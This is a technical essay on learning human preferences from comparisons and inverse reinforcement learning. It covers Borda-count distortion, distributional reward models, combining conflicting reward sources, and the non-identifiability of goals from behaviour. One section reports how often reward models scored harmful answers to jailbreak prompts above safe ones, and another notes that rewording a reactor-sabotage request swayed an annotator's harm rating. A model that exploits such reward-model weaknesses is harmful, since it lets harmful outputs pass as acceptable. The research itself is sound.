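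| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.575 |
| B preferred to C | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.575 |
| A preferred to C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

B now leads with a Borda count of 0.575, against 0.463 for A and C. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option's comparison with itself as half a win, which moves all the figures towards 0.5 but does not change their order.) B leads because Ana only slightly prefers A to B, so she picks the wrong one more often than Ben, who prefers B to A more strongly.

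The fitted scores put B only 0.06 above the other two, although its average value is 0.1 higher. A single person who valued the options at about 0.31, 0.37 and 0.31 would produce exactly the same pooled data, so the reward model again describes someone who does not exist. The fit is perfect in this symmetrical example, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the choices of a mixed population.

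Borda count often favours compromises, which suits Ana and Ben, but it can rank options very differently from average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it. Mentioning the grant has a higher average value but a lower Borda count than omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

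The ranking also depends on which options the developers put in front of annotators. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses:

| Response | Value to first type | Value to second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Responses 1 and 2 appear equally often as comparison candidates. If response 3 makes up 2 per cent of the candidates, Borda count puts response 2 first, which also has the best average. If response 3 makes up 4 per cent, response 1 moves ahead, although nobody's values have changed. More data would not help, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

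*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits how bad the result can be. If all values lie between 0 and 1 and people follow the Boltzmann model, the option with the best average is worth at most

[(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))]²

times as much as the Borda winner. At β = 5 this is about 6.4. As β approaches 0 the factor approaches 1, so noisier people allow a better guarantee, provided there is enough data. As β grows the guarantee disappears. Without noise, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, because a ranking does not show how much better one option is than the next. They add that Borda count can give annotators a reason to misreport.

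### Estimating a spread of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's inputs. An annotator's identity is one example. To account for it, they propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each option instead of one score. One version gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and predicts

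P(a preferred to b) = Φ[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible values. The spread represents differences that would remain even with unlimited data. For the restaurants, an ideal estimate would give A a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, because its value is 0.6 to one person and 0 to the other. B would have a mean of 0.4 and no spread.

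The researchers tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic. In one half, annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers pooled the halves without labeling which half each comparison came from. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it gave the higher score to the response that annotators had chosen as more helpful. A cautious score is the first percentile of an option's estimated values.

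| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

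Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means, so the improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring. The researchers compared scores on prepared pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot with them.

The models also detected the mixture. In the version that estimates a mean and a spread, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the estimated variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. In the categorical version, the corresponding figures were 63, 53 and 41 per cent. A figure means little without a comparison from the same method, since 53 per cent was the result for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second.

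Caution works here because a helpful answer to a dangerous request scores well on one criterion and very badly on the other. Caution would also favour B for Ana and Ben, since they agree on that option. But it would make the college chatbot worse, because information about the Pell Grant is valuable to a few students and a slight nuisance to the rest. The low percentiles of its value across students are therefore negative, and a cautious system would leave it out.

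Later work has found that comparisons alone are a weak basis for estimating the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. In their tests, models with a mean and a spread performed about as well as standard ones. After training on one dataset, for example, models with a mean and a spread scored 78.7 per cent on a common benchmark, and standard models scored 79.4 per cent.

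The proposed solution adds two coarse labels for each response: whether its quality passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine both the mean and the spread. With these labels, accuracy in the same test rose to between 79.9 and 83.8 per cent. But the labels came from other AI models, not from the people whose disagreement the spread is supposed to measure, so part of the gain may reflect those models' judgement.

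A separate spread for each option also leaves out how the values go together. It can show that people differ about A and about C, but not that the person who likes A also dislikes C. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids this by learning a small set of complete reward functions whose choices split in the same proportions as the annotators' choices. The set can be small because the reward functions of k randomly chosen annotators reproduce the splits with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), or 0.05 for five annotators.

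Ana's and Ben's separate reward functions would reproduce their pooled comparisons exactly. But if Ana and Ben make no mistakes, so would any ranking paired with its reverse. In one such pair, one person ranks B first and the other ranks it last, so the pooled data don't show that B is acceptable to both Ana and Ben.

### Keeping track of who said what

Disagreement is hard to interpret largely because comparisons are anonymous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that very different populations can produce an even split in anonymous comparisons. Everyone may be answering at random, half may firmly prefer each option, or nobody may have a preference but the form required a choice. An assistant should respond differently in each case, but it can't tell which one applies.

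Asking the same person twice distinguishes random answers from lasting disagreement between people. Suppose half of a large group is like Ana and half like Ben, with β = 5. Two people drawn at random disagree about A and C half the time, but one person asked twice gives conflicting answers only 9 per cent of the time. If everyone answered at random, both figures would be 50 per cent. Adding a "no preference" button identifies the people who chose only because the form made them.

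Repetition is useful here because the assistant knows both answers came from the same person. But the method assumes the second answer is a fresh judgement. Someone who remembers their first answer and sticks to it will look more decided than they are.

Knowing which person gave each answer is not always enough to rank options by their average value. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured. By contrast, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of times each person repeats a comparison, two populations can give the same distribution of answers even though their average values rank the options in opposite orders.

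An assistant in a group chat can usually see who wrote each message, so it doesn't need to pool Ana's instructions with Ben's.

### When a shared objective is right

Suppose Ana and Ben are booking dinner for a visiting client, and each has separately asked her what she likes. There is now one objective to infer, the client's, and "do A" and "do C" cannot both be accurate reports of her favourite. Giving 60 per cent to the mild objective is then sensible, because two people could most easily describe a client differently if her preferences were mild.

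Agreement is stronger evidence in this setting too. With the same three candidates, one report of "do A" raises the probability of the candidate with values 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 0.70. A second independent report raises it to 0.87 and a third to 0.94. The separate model would lose this information because it treats each report as evidence only about the person who gave it.

The instructions are some evidence about which model applies. With the same candidates, the pair "do A" and "do C" has a probability of 0.114 under the separate model and 0.042 under the shared model, so the disagreement favours separate objectives by a factor of about 2.7. If Ana and Ben had both said "do A", their agreement would have favoured a shared objective by a factor of about 1.7. This evidence is weak, and what the assistant knows about the task, such as whose dinner it is, will often matter more.

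When people share an objective, watching several of them can reveal things that watching only one never would. Suppose Ana walks through a park to a café every morning. She may like the park or the café. Watching someone with the same tastes whose route to the café doesn't go through the park would help show which.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this precise for people who plan ahead and choose with Boltzmann noise. Let π(a | s) be the probability that a person takes action a in situation s. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which measures how much the next step counts relative to the present one. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each situation, the reward function

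r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. The person's choices do not determine v, so an observer cannot separate immediate rewards from future ones. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards but only 30 independent facts about behaviour, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of v. A one-off choice such as Ana's has no later situations, so her choice probabilities would reveal her values up to an added constant.

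Cao and colleagues prove that observing two people with the same reward function can remove the ambiguity, again up to a constant, if they have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test a computer can run. The test builds a matrix from the two environments and checks its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. For S situations, the reward function is recoverable exactly when the rank is 2S − 1.

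They also found that no number of people is enough when the situation includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days doesn't affect anyone's choices, so those choices can't reveal it. For the same reason, an assistant can plan well without knowing about the bonus.

These results are fragile in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies people who share a reward function but plan over different, unknown periods. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits the behaviour or exactly one does (up to an added constant), and that one may be wrong. Small departures from optimal behaviour also matter. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example that passes the rank test,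 but in which both people look nearly optimal under the exact opposite of their true reward function.

The equations can also show when it is wrong to assume that people share a goal. With two people and three actions available in each of S situations, there are 3S equations but only 2S unknowns. The equations have a solution if the two people share a reward function, but usually have none if their reward functions differ. This check requires each person's choice probabilities in every situation, which is far more than an assistant can learn from one instruction from each person.

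## When two inferred objectives contradict each other

One person can also give conflicting evidence about what they want. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always eats cake. An assistant will be confident that she prefers toast if it learns from her words, but cake if it learns from her choices.

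The usual way to combine two such sources is to multiply their likelihoods, as the shared model does. *MAVRL* (2026) still does this to learn one reward function from several kinds of feedback. But when two confident sources contradict each other, every candidate objective makes at least one of them unlikely.

Suppose Ana is dining alone. She says "do A", but on her last visit she chose C. With the three candidates from the previous section and β = 5, the mild objective gets 60 per cent of the posterior. If the assistant assumes β = 20, the mild objective gets 99.9 per cent, even though it gives each observation a probability of only 0.11 and the pair a probability of 0.01. Its share is so high because each of the other candidates gives one of the observations a probability of about 6 in a million. Normalising the posterior to add up to 1 hides how badly even the best candidate fits.

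The same thing happens with normally distributed errors. If one source puts a value at 0 and another puts it at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior from a flat prior is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, exactly as it would be if both sources had put the value at 5. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) points out that models of this kind always compromise between conflicting information, and suggests leaving some probability that a source is irrelevant.

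Krasheninnikov and colleagues take the contradiction as a sign that at least one observation model is misspecified, because two accurate models would rarely disagree so strongly about one person. Alice may have named toast to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily but give in to cake in weak moments. Better models of human bias would help, but nobody can expect a perfect one. The researchers therefore want the assistant to fall back on a broader distribution over objectives and learn more before settling on one.

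Statisticians can broaden a posterior more simply by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, recommend this because even a small error in a model can have a large effect on its conclusions. In Ana's case, a power of 1/4 lowers the probability of the mild objective from 99.9 to 77 per cent. But it can't change the order of the candidates, so the two objectives that the evidence points to remain less probable than the mild one, which neither source supports.

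### What a broader distribution should contain

Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume the assistant acts while it is still learning. It has to earn some reward now, learn more about the objective, and preserve options it may need later. For example, a household robot should be able to bake a cake without first learning how its owner wants the walls painted.

In one of their examples, an assistant books a flight for Alice. The flights cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as a loss of 1 point per dollar and 9 points per hour. Her past choices of cheap flights suggest the reverse, 9 points per dollar and 1 per hour. The researchers want the combined distribution to have four properties:

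- It should leave room for errors in single features. One source may be right about money and the other about time, so the distribution should include every way of taking one source's figure for each. If a dollar and an hour both cost 1 point, for instance, the five-hour flight is best, although neither source would choose it.
- It should leave room for intermediate trade-offs. If a dollar costs Alice 4 points and an hour 6, the two-hour flight is best. Each of the four flights is best under some trade-off between the two sources, so the assistant should check with her before booking.
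- It should be informative where the sources agree. If both lead to an aisle seat, most rewards in the distribution should too, and the assistant need not ask about seats.
- It should be balanced. Rewards drawn from it should lead to the cheapest flight about as often as to the shortest one, or an assistant that tries to keep both options open will neglect one of them.

The first and third properties are in tension because the more an assistant relies on what the sources agree about, the less protection it has if they share a mistake.

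### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The researchers' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from two complete reward functions and looks for rewards that produce behaviour in between. It borrows from inverse reward design the assumption that each reward leads to good behaviour, for some task, in the environment its author had in mind. MIRD draws one reward from the combined distribution in three steps:

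1. Draw a mixing proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours. A share b comes from an agent that follows the first reward, and the rest from an agent that follows the second. Both agents choose with Boltzmann noise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

Repeating these steps many times gives the distribution. In the experiments, the rule for drawing b favoured lopsided mixtures, with one source's share above nine tenths in about 41 per cent of draws.

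MIRD summarises behaviour by counting features, such as cakes baked or dollars spent, and assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of these counts. The first theorem concerns the average counts F that a reward leads to. For every reward in the distribution,

F = α × F₁ + (1 − α) × F₂

for some α between 0 and 1, where F₁ and F₂ are the averages that the two original rewards lead to. This is true of the simulated behaviours by construction, and the version of inverse reinforcement learning that MIRD uses finds a reward that reproduces the averages in its data. The agent must act with the same β as in the simulation. The theorem guarantees the third property, because if both sources lead to one aisle seat per trip, any mixture of them does too. If b is equally likely to favour either source, MIRD also has the fourth.

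The second theorem is that an agent following any reward in the distribution earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two sources. True reward is a weighted sum of the same counts, so a mixture's return lies between the two original returns. By the same argument, the agent can never do better than it would by following the better source, so the guarantee is of little use if both sources are poor.

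MIRD generally lacks the first two properties, and its result can be odd, as in the flight example. An even mixture of the shortest and cheapest flights averages about $5 and five hours. Dollars plus hours come to 10 for those flights but only 7 and 8 for the two middle ones, so a reward that often led to the middle flights would give averages too low to match the mixture. The only weighted sum of dollars and hours that reproduces the mixture rewards spending money and sitting on planes.

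A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") simulates agents that follow every combination of the two sources' feature weights. There are four combinations with two features and up to 1,024 with ten. Simulating all of them gives MIRD-IF the first two properties, but it may depart from behaviour on which the two sources agree.

### Cake, toast and pasta

The researchers tested these methods in a small simulated kitchen called Cooking. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. It cannot undo these steps.

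To keep options open, the robot used a form of attainable utility preservation, which *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes as penalising an agent for shifts in its ability to achieve other goals. Krasheninnikov and colleagues counted only losses of ability. The robot gives each action the score

expected reward − λ × average loss

where λ sets how cautious it is. The loss is how much less the robot could earn in future after the action than after doing nothing, averaged over rewards drawn from the distribution. The penalty applies when the robot chooses an action and not when it makes a plan, so it can start on a plan that might end in cake and stop before the step that rules out toast.

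"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" compares MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods that combine the numbers directly. One adds the two rewards together, and another averages them in random proportions. Two others pick or average the combinations of feature weights, and the last assumes normally distributed errors.

| Values from the two sources | Desired behaviour | Methods that succeeded |
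|---|---|---|
| Cake 3 and pasta 1; toast 3 and pasta 1 | Keep the flour, in case both sources are wrong about their favourite | MIRD-IF, Gaussian, both methods that use feature combinations |
| The same | Make dough, because neither source would lead to pasta | MIRD, adding, averaging the two rewards |
| Both favour cake | Bake a cake | All except Gaussian |
| Toast 1; cake between 0.01 and 0.7 | Make dough, then stop | MIRD most reliably, followed by MIRD-IF |

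The first two tests have the same inputs but require opposite behaviour, so no method could pass both. A robot that keeps the flour is safe if both sources overrate their favourites, but it gets nothing done. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how likely such errors are, and the two reward functions contain no information about that.

The Gaussian method was cautious even when the sources agreed. In the third test, it assigned a probability of about 22 per cent to cake being bad, so the robot baked nothing. MIRD and MIRD-IF had a milder version of this problem in the fourth test. They sometimes inferred that dough was bad, so the robot did nothing.

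Cooking is a toy environment. The robot knows exactly what every action does, and no people took part. The researchers set nearly all the rewards by hand and did not test an assistant that asks questions, which is the main use for intermediate trade-offs. Scaling up would be hard because each draw from MIRD requires a full round of inverse reinforcement learning.

### When both people are right

With Alice, the assistant hedges between two accounts of what she wants, at least one of which is wrong. Its accounts of what Ana and Ben want could both be correct. The mixing proportion would then set how much say each person gets, instead of measuring how far to trust each source.

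Suppose the assistant knows both of their reward functions and applies MIRD with equal shares and β = 20. The simulated diners choose A and C 49 per cent of the time each and B about 2 per cent of the time. The single reward function that explains this values A and C equally and B 0.17 lower, whereas the average of Ana's and Ben's real values puts B 0.1 higher. At β = 5, B still comes out 0.07 lower, and no other mixing proportion makes it the favourite. The person "in between" therefore likes both extremes and dislikes the compromise. (This assumes that the features record which restaurant the diners chose.)

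Averaging the two reward functions directly does better here. It makes B the best option whenever Ana's share is between one third and two thirds. Krasheninnikov and colleagues object that averaging can lead to an option without a feature that both sources' choices share. For example, if A and C both have a terrace and B doesn't, averaging may still lead to B. The shared terrace is a clue to what someone wants if both sources describe that person, but if they describe two people, it may be a coincidence and B may still be the best compromise.

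The worst-case theorem also guarantees Ana and Ben very little. Their total stays at about 0.6 under every reward in the distribution, although B would give them 0.8. Ana alone is guaranteed only the 0 she would get if the assistant did what Ben asked.

Other methods keep the objectives apart. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews several that sort mixed demonstrations into clusters and infer a separate reward function for each. An assistant that can see who sent each message can group the messages by sender instead of having to infer the clusters.

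If Ana wanted cake and Ben wanted toast, making dough would still be a sensible first step, since both need it. Whether the robot should then pause is less clear. Alice can resolve her contradiction by explaining which source was misleading, but Ana and Ben have nothing to correct, so waiting won't reveal a single true objective. Waiting is still useful if they negotiate in the meantime, or if the robot learns how much each of them would mind the other's choice, but if the robot never bakes the dough, both go hungry.

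Balance also means something different when the two sources are two people. In the fourth test, the robot was supposed to protect the cake even when one source valued it at 0.01 and the other valued toast at 1. That is reasonable if both sources describe one person's reward on different scales. But if the numbers are two people's values on a common scale, the robot would be denying one person a full point to protect a hundredth of a point for the other.

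The robot also protects only the options that matter under the rewards it considers. If Cara wanted pasta and nobody had asked her, the robot would use up her flour. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in simulated grids, where an assistant tries to increase one user's control over future events. In 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions, a bystander ended up with less control than under a reference assistant.

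### Noise, a wrong model or different goals

A contradiction between Ana's and Ben's instructions has three broad explanations. At least one instruction may be noise, such as a slip or an answer from someone with no settled preference. The assistant may have the wrong model of how Ana and Ben choose what to say. Or they may want different things. A reasonable rule of thumb is to check first whether each person is self-consistent, and then whether the assistant can explain each person's messages separately. If both checks succeed but no single objective explains both people's messages, different goals are the most likely explanation.

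The first check needs a baseline, because even careful people sometimes change their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often in harder cases. If two people had the same usual answer and departed from it independently at those rates, they would disagree 11 to 32 per cent of the time. One disagreement about dinner could therefore be noise, but disagreeing nine times in ten could not. The order of the answers also matters, because someone who changes once and keeps the new answer has probably changed their mind.

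The assistant should reword the question as well as repeat it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated one request for help in sabotaging a reactor at 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. Averaging across people may not remove this kind of noise. In the same dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so an average over everyone would be biased towards leniency.

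For the second check, the assistant can estimate β along with the objective. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) did this with a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In their example, a person keeps pushing the arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives includes height above the table. The estimated β is then low for every candidate, which suggests that the model is missing something.

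A low β would also describe someone who answers at random, so the assistant needs both checks. Someone the assistant has misunderstood will keep giving the same puzzling answer. Bobu and colleagues warn that a wrong model with many candidate objectives can explain each input fairly well, so the error can look like slight noise until much more evidence arrives.

A model can also fit well and be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a robot with false assumptions about which options a person had can, in the worst case, infer the opposite of what that person wants. For example, Ana may have asked for A only because she thought B was closed. People can understand a question differently too, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks miss these differences because each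 annotator applies their own reading consistently.

| Explanation | The same person, asked again | Model of each person separately | Further observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers go back and forth | Fits only with a low β | More repeats, with new wording and order |
| Wrong model | Answers stay the same | Fits poorly, or fails when the options change | A different menu, or asking what they meant |
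| Different goals | Answers stay the same | Fits well, but no one objective fits both people | Each person's opinion of B and of the other's reasons |

Repeated questions also affect how strongly a single contradiction supports separate objectives. At β = 5, Ana's and Ben's instructions favoured separate objectives by a factor of only 2.7. If repeated answers show that both people are reliable enough to justify β = 20, the factor rises to about 35.

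Asking people for their reasons can separate slips from considered views. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence followed from another and explain each answer. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all the explanations, including their own, with names removed. They stood by 89 per cent of their own explanations. Removing the answers that annotators no longer supported reduced the average number of different answers per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained. If Ana reads Ben's reasons, accepts that they make sense for him and still wants A, their disagreement is unlikely to be due to a slip.

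In larger groups, a statistical model can do some of this sorting. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows each group of annotators to have its own correct answer and estimates how often each individual ignores it. In simulations with a majority and a minority group, its estimates of individual reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a model that assumes one correct answer for everyone. The method needs several people in each group. If Ana and Ben each form a group of one, the model has nobody to compare them with and can't distinguish a slip from a sincere answer.

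## Mistaken choices and the strength of preferences

By asking Ana repeatedly, an assistant can learn how consistently she asks for A, but not whether she wants A, because a person can make the same mistake every time. To infer her goals from her choices, the assistant has to assume something about how well she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations can supply that assumption.

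### Separating what people want from how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help.

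Their first step is to show that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner may produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. So whatever a system does based on its guess about the reward function, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under at least one of the reward functions it cannot rule out.

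Statisticians often escape results like this by favouring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose Ana always says "do A". All of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B, 0 for C | Ana wants A |
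| Says "do A" whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Ana wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for saying "do A", 0 for saying anything else | Ana likes saying "do A" |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for saying "do A", 0 for saying anything else | Ana hates saying "do A" |
| Picks the worst option | −0.6 for A, −0.4 for B, 0 for C | Ana wants C |

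The explanations in the three middle rows are degenerate, meaning that they only restate what Ana does. A short program can produce her behaviour from the simplest explanation, and another short program can build any of the degenerate ones from her behaviour. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

The last row reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first row. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program's length changes by little more than a minus sign.

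Exactly opposite goals can explain the same choice, even if the person isn't perverse. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that she will. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to flatter him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

The final step is the claim that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour, one that matches our judgements about who is being irrational, is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as mistakes, and they change their minds when someone argues with them.

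Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complex, so a reasonable explanation could be very long and still be the shortest one. But the reversed explanation is about as simple as the reasonable one, however complex that one is, and this doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### What a few assumptions can fix

An assistant with several principals might assume that they all choose in the same way, and so use everyone's behaviour to learn about one shared planner. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) considered the same assumption for one person doing several tasks. They point out that it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person has the opposite preferences and chooses the worst option in every task.

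The same ambiguity arises with several people. In the Boltzmann model, changing the sign of both β and a person's values leaves their choice probabilities the same. Ana, with β = 5 and values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for options A, B and C, names each option with the same probability as someone with β = −5 and values of 0, 0.2 and 0.6. (Adding 0.6 to each reversed value keeps them from being negative and doesn't affect choices.) Ben's reversed values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The pair's reversed values total 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, so B, which is really the best option for them, looks like the worst.

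A shared planner rules out reversing one person's goals and not another's. With ten people, it cuts the possible combinations of reversed and unreversed goals from 1,024 to two. The assistant still needs a way to tell whether all the goals are reversed or none are.

It may be enough to assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, since this makes β positive and removes the reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as choosing well and observation alone cannot establish them. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

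Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid. Some agents looked only a few steps ahead, for example, and others underestimated the risk of slipping. One version of the system assumed that the agents were close to optimal. The other was given the reward function for some of the tasks and could learn the agents' biases from those. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But they had to represent the agents' planning with a neural network, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

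*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that people make good use of their limited time and attention. This would rule out many strange planners without requiring a complete list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could apply the assumption in practice, and they object that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

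### Which modelling errors matter

Even a sensible model of people will be wrong in its details. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are tolerable with unlimited data. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best behaviour as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

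| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong β, and nothing else |
| Perfect choice | None | None, and even a correct model does not determine the ranking |

The looser standard is enough if Ana is dining alone. The assistant will find her favourite as long as she names it more often than anything else, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. When she dines with Ben, the assistant must also know how B compares with the other options for each of them, so the looser standard is not enough.

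A wrong β does no harm under either standard because behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about demonstrations. If an expert's β is twice what the system assumes, the system infers rewards that are twice their true size but otherwise correct.

Other errors can be much worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. The paper measures the distance between reward functions from 0, when they rank behaviours the same way, to 1, when their rankings are exact opposites. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which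 the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

The formula from Cao and colleagues helps explain this, because it contains a function v that behaviour doesn't determine. The effects of v cancel out only at the discount factor the system has assumed. Since v can be arbitrarily large, even a slightly different discount factor can leave a large error. Mistakes about the consequences of people's actions cause a similar problem.

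A small error in the record of someone's behaviour can also reverse the result. If a person picks A over C 51 per cent of the time, a shift of two percentage points makes C look better. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the size of rewards, so it counts this as a complete reversal even though the person barely prefers A. The same shift would hardly matter for someone who picks A 95 per cent of the time. Their theorems describe the worst case, not how often such errors occur.

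In practice, a system's model of how people choose is likely to be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, while behavioural research suggests that both assumptions are often false. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test the effect of a wrong model. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than changing from one kind of irrationality to another. In one example, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it could not see a better one further away. A system that assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

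Even a wrong β is harmless only if the person's true β is the same for every question. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. In one example, a person values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, but compares B with C ten times as attentively as A with C. With one choice of numbers, they prefer

- A to B 60 per cent of the time
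- A to C 60 per cent of the time
- B to C 88 per cent of the time.

In each pair, the better option wins most of the votes. But B wins an average of 64 per cent of the votes in its comparisons and A wins only 60 per cent, so a standard reward model ranks B first even though A is better. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different chatbots, and found patterns that no single set of scores could produce and that chance alone did not explain.

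### How strongly each person feels

Multiplying all of Ana's values by the same number can change which option is best for Ana and Ben together, even though it never changes which option is best for Ana alone. The table compares two versions of Ana.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana with β = 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
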